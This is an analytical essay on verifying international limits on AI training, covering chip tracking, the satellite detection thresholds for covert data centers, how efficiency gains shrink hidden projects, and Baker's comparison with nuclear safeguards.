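Epoch AI has linked most of the world's AI chips to an owner but has located far fewer. It traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report these figures, call the units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, because the total matches Epoch AI's count of those. The data centers that Epoch AI has identified individually hold only 15% of the total.

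Koopmanschap and Barten think better research could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave roughly a million with no known owner. That number is a very rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A dangerous project would need far fewer chips, so ownership records cannot rule one out.

Satellites can help detect a covert data center if it is large. Its most recognizable feature is its cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller.

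| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Detectable by satellite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, rare on such a small building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Probably not |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, and the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | No |

The 10 MW detection limit comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. His program recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. But the largest of those four used 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also do better than a researcher with public images.

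Other facts favor concealment. Nobody had tried to conceal the sites in Clymer's sample. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. By the specifications Blablová and Rahman list, a B200 does about 60% more than an H100, so a 10 MW site full of B200s would hold about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

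A state could also split a project among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a training run that needs 100,000 H100s and divides them among 20 data centers, with 5,000 chips in each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Splitting the work might raise the cost by 30%, which Scher and Thiergart think a government would gladly pay.

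Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors should concentrate on tracking chips rather than buildings. More than 80% of the electricity that data centers use is unrelated to AI, so inspectors would waste much of their time on irrelevant sites, some of which hold government secrets. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. They would still watch for new data centers as a supplement to tracking chips.

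Tracking would probably work for new chips, but companies have already sold millions. A state could leave some of those chips out of its first declaration, and even perfect tracking of later chips would not expose them. Inspectors had the same problem with the plutonium that North Korea made before they arrived.

### How fast a hidden program could shrink

A project needs fewer chips each year to train an equally capable AI model, because developers keep finding more efficient training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 100,000/6^t after t years to produce an equally capable model in the same time.

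| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 16,700 | 17 MW |
| 2 | 2,800 | 2.8 MW |
| 3 | 460 | 0.5 MW |

After about 15 months, the run would drop below 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which satellite detection starts to become difficult. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, it would drop below that size after about 25 months.

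The example is simpler than reality. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the size of the training run, so small projects may gain less than large ones. The calculation also holds the model's capability fixed. A state that wants to keep up with the world's best models will still need as many chips as its competitors, and that many chips are hard to hide, but a state that only wants to match the best model of two years ago will need fewer. The problem is therefore worst under an agreement that stops progress at the frontier, because a hidden project would then have as long as it needed to catch up.

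Research is even easier to hide than training. A study that Scher cites found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which would fit in a single server. Ideas that work in small tests often fail at larger scale, so a serious project would eventually need more chips, but inspectors are unlikely to find the early work by looking for chips.

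They might have more success with people. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter, and suggests offering informers money and asylum for their families. The nuclear cases support this, since insiders such as Vanunu revealed what inspectors had not seen. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and a project with fewer people has fewer potential informers.

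### Baker's qualified optimism

In a 2023 study that he wrote mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, Baker argued that the main problems of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than those governments had already managed with nuclear weapons. His argument covered only training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips, and it depended on two conditions. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets. Governments would also have to set up an incomplete system early, and make it flexible enough to improve quickly once they had the political will.

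His argument about secrecy is persuasive. American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles under soft covers that hid their design, and IAEA inspectors work close to secret centrifuge technology. If states accepted that, they could probably accept inspectors in a data center. He notes that the IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022 and estimates that inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same or less. He points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the IAEA's, all grew out of weaker ones.

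He overstates how well nuclear safeguards have worked. He writes that no state has attempted to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, but Iraq's leaders ordered such a diversion in 1990. His claim is true only if preparations do not count as an attempt, or if Iraq's fuel contained slightly less than a significant quantity.

He also finds no known major failure of comprehensive safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol. But he acknowledges that the combination has hardly been tested, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon while applying both. Since he wrote, inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, which shows that even a good inspection system can do little once a government stops cooperating.

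His cost estimate depends on the rules covering few sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If inspectors also had to cover the smaller sites, they could have more than ten times as many to visit. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, they could need to cover those sites within two or three years of an agreement.

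In the 2025 study with Kulp and others, Baker is more specific than before about what is missing. He still thinks that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but only after solving a long list of technical problems. He has always conceded that governments worry less about AI than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and so may be less willing to accept expensive inspections.

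His advice to start early with an imperfect system is sound, but the IAEA took 36 years to get from its first safeguards rules to the Additional Protocol. An agreement that set its limits by the number of chips might need its first revision within a year.
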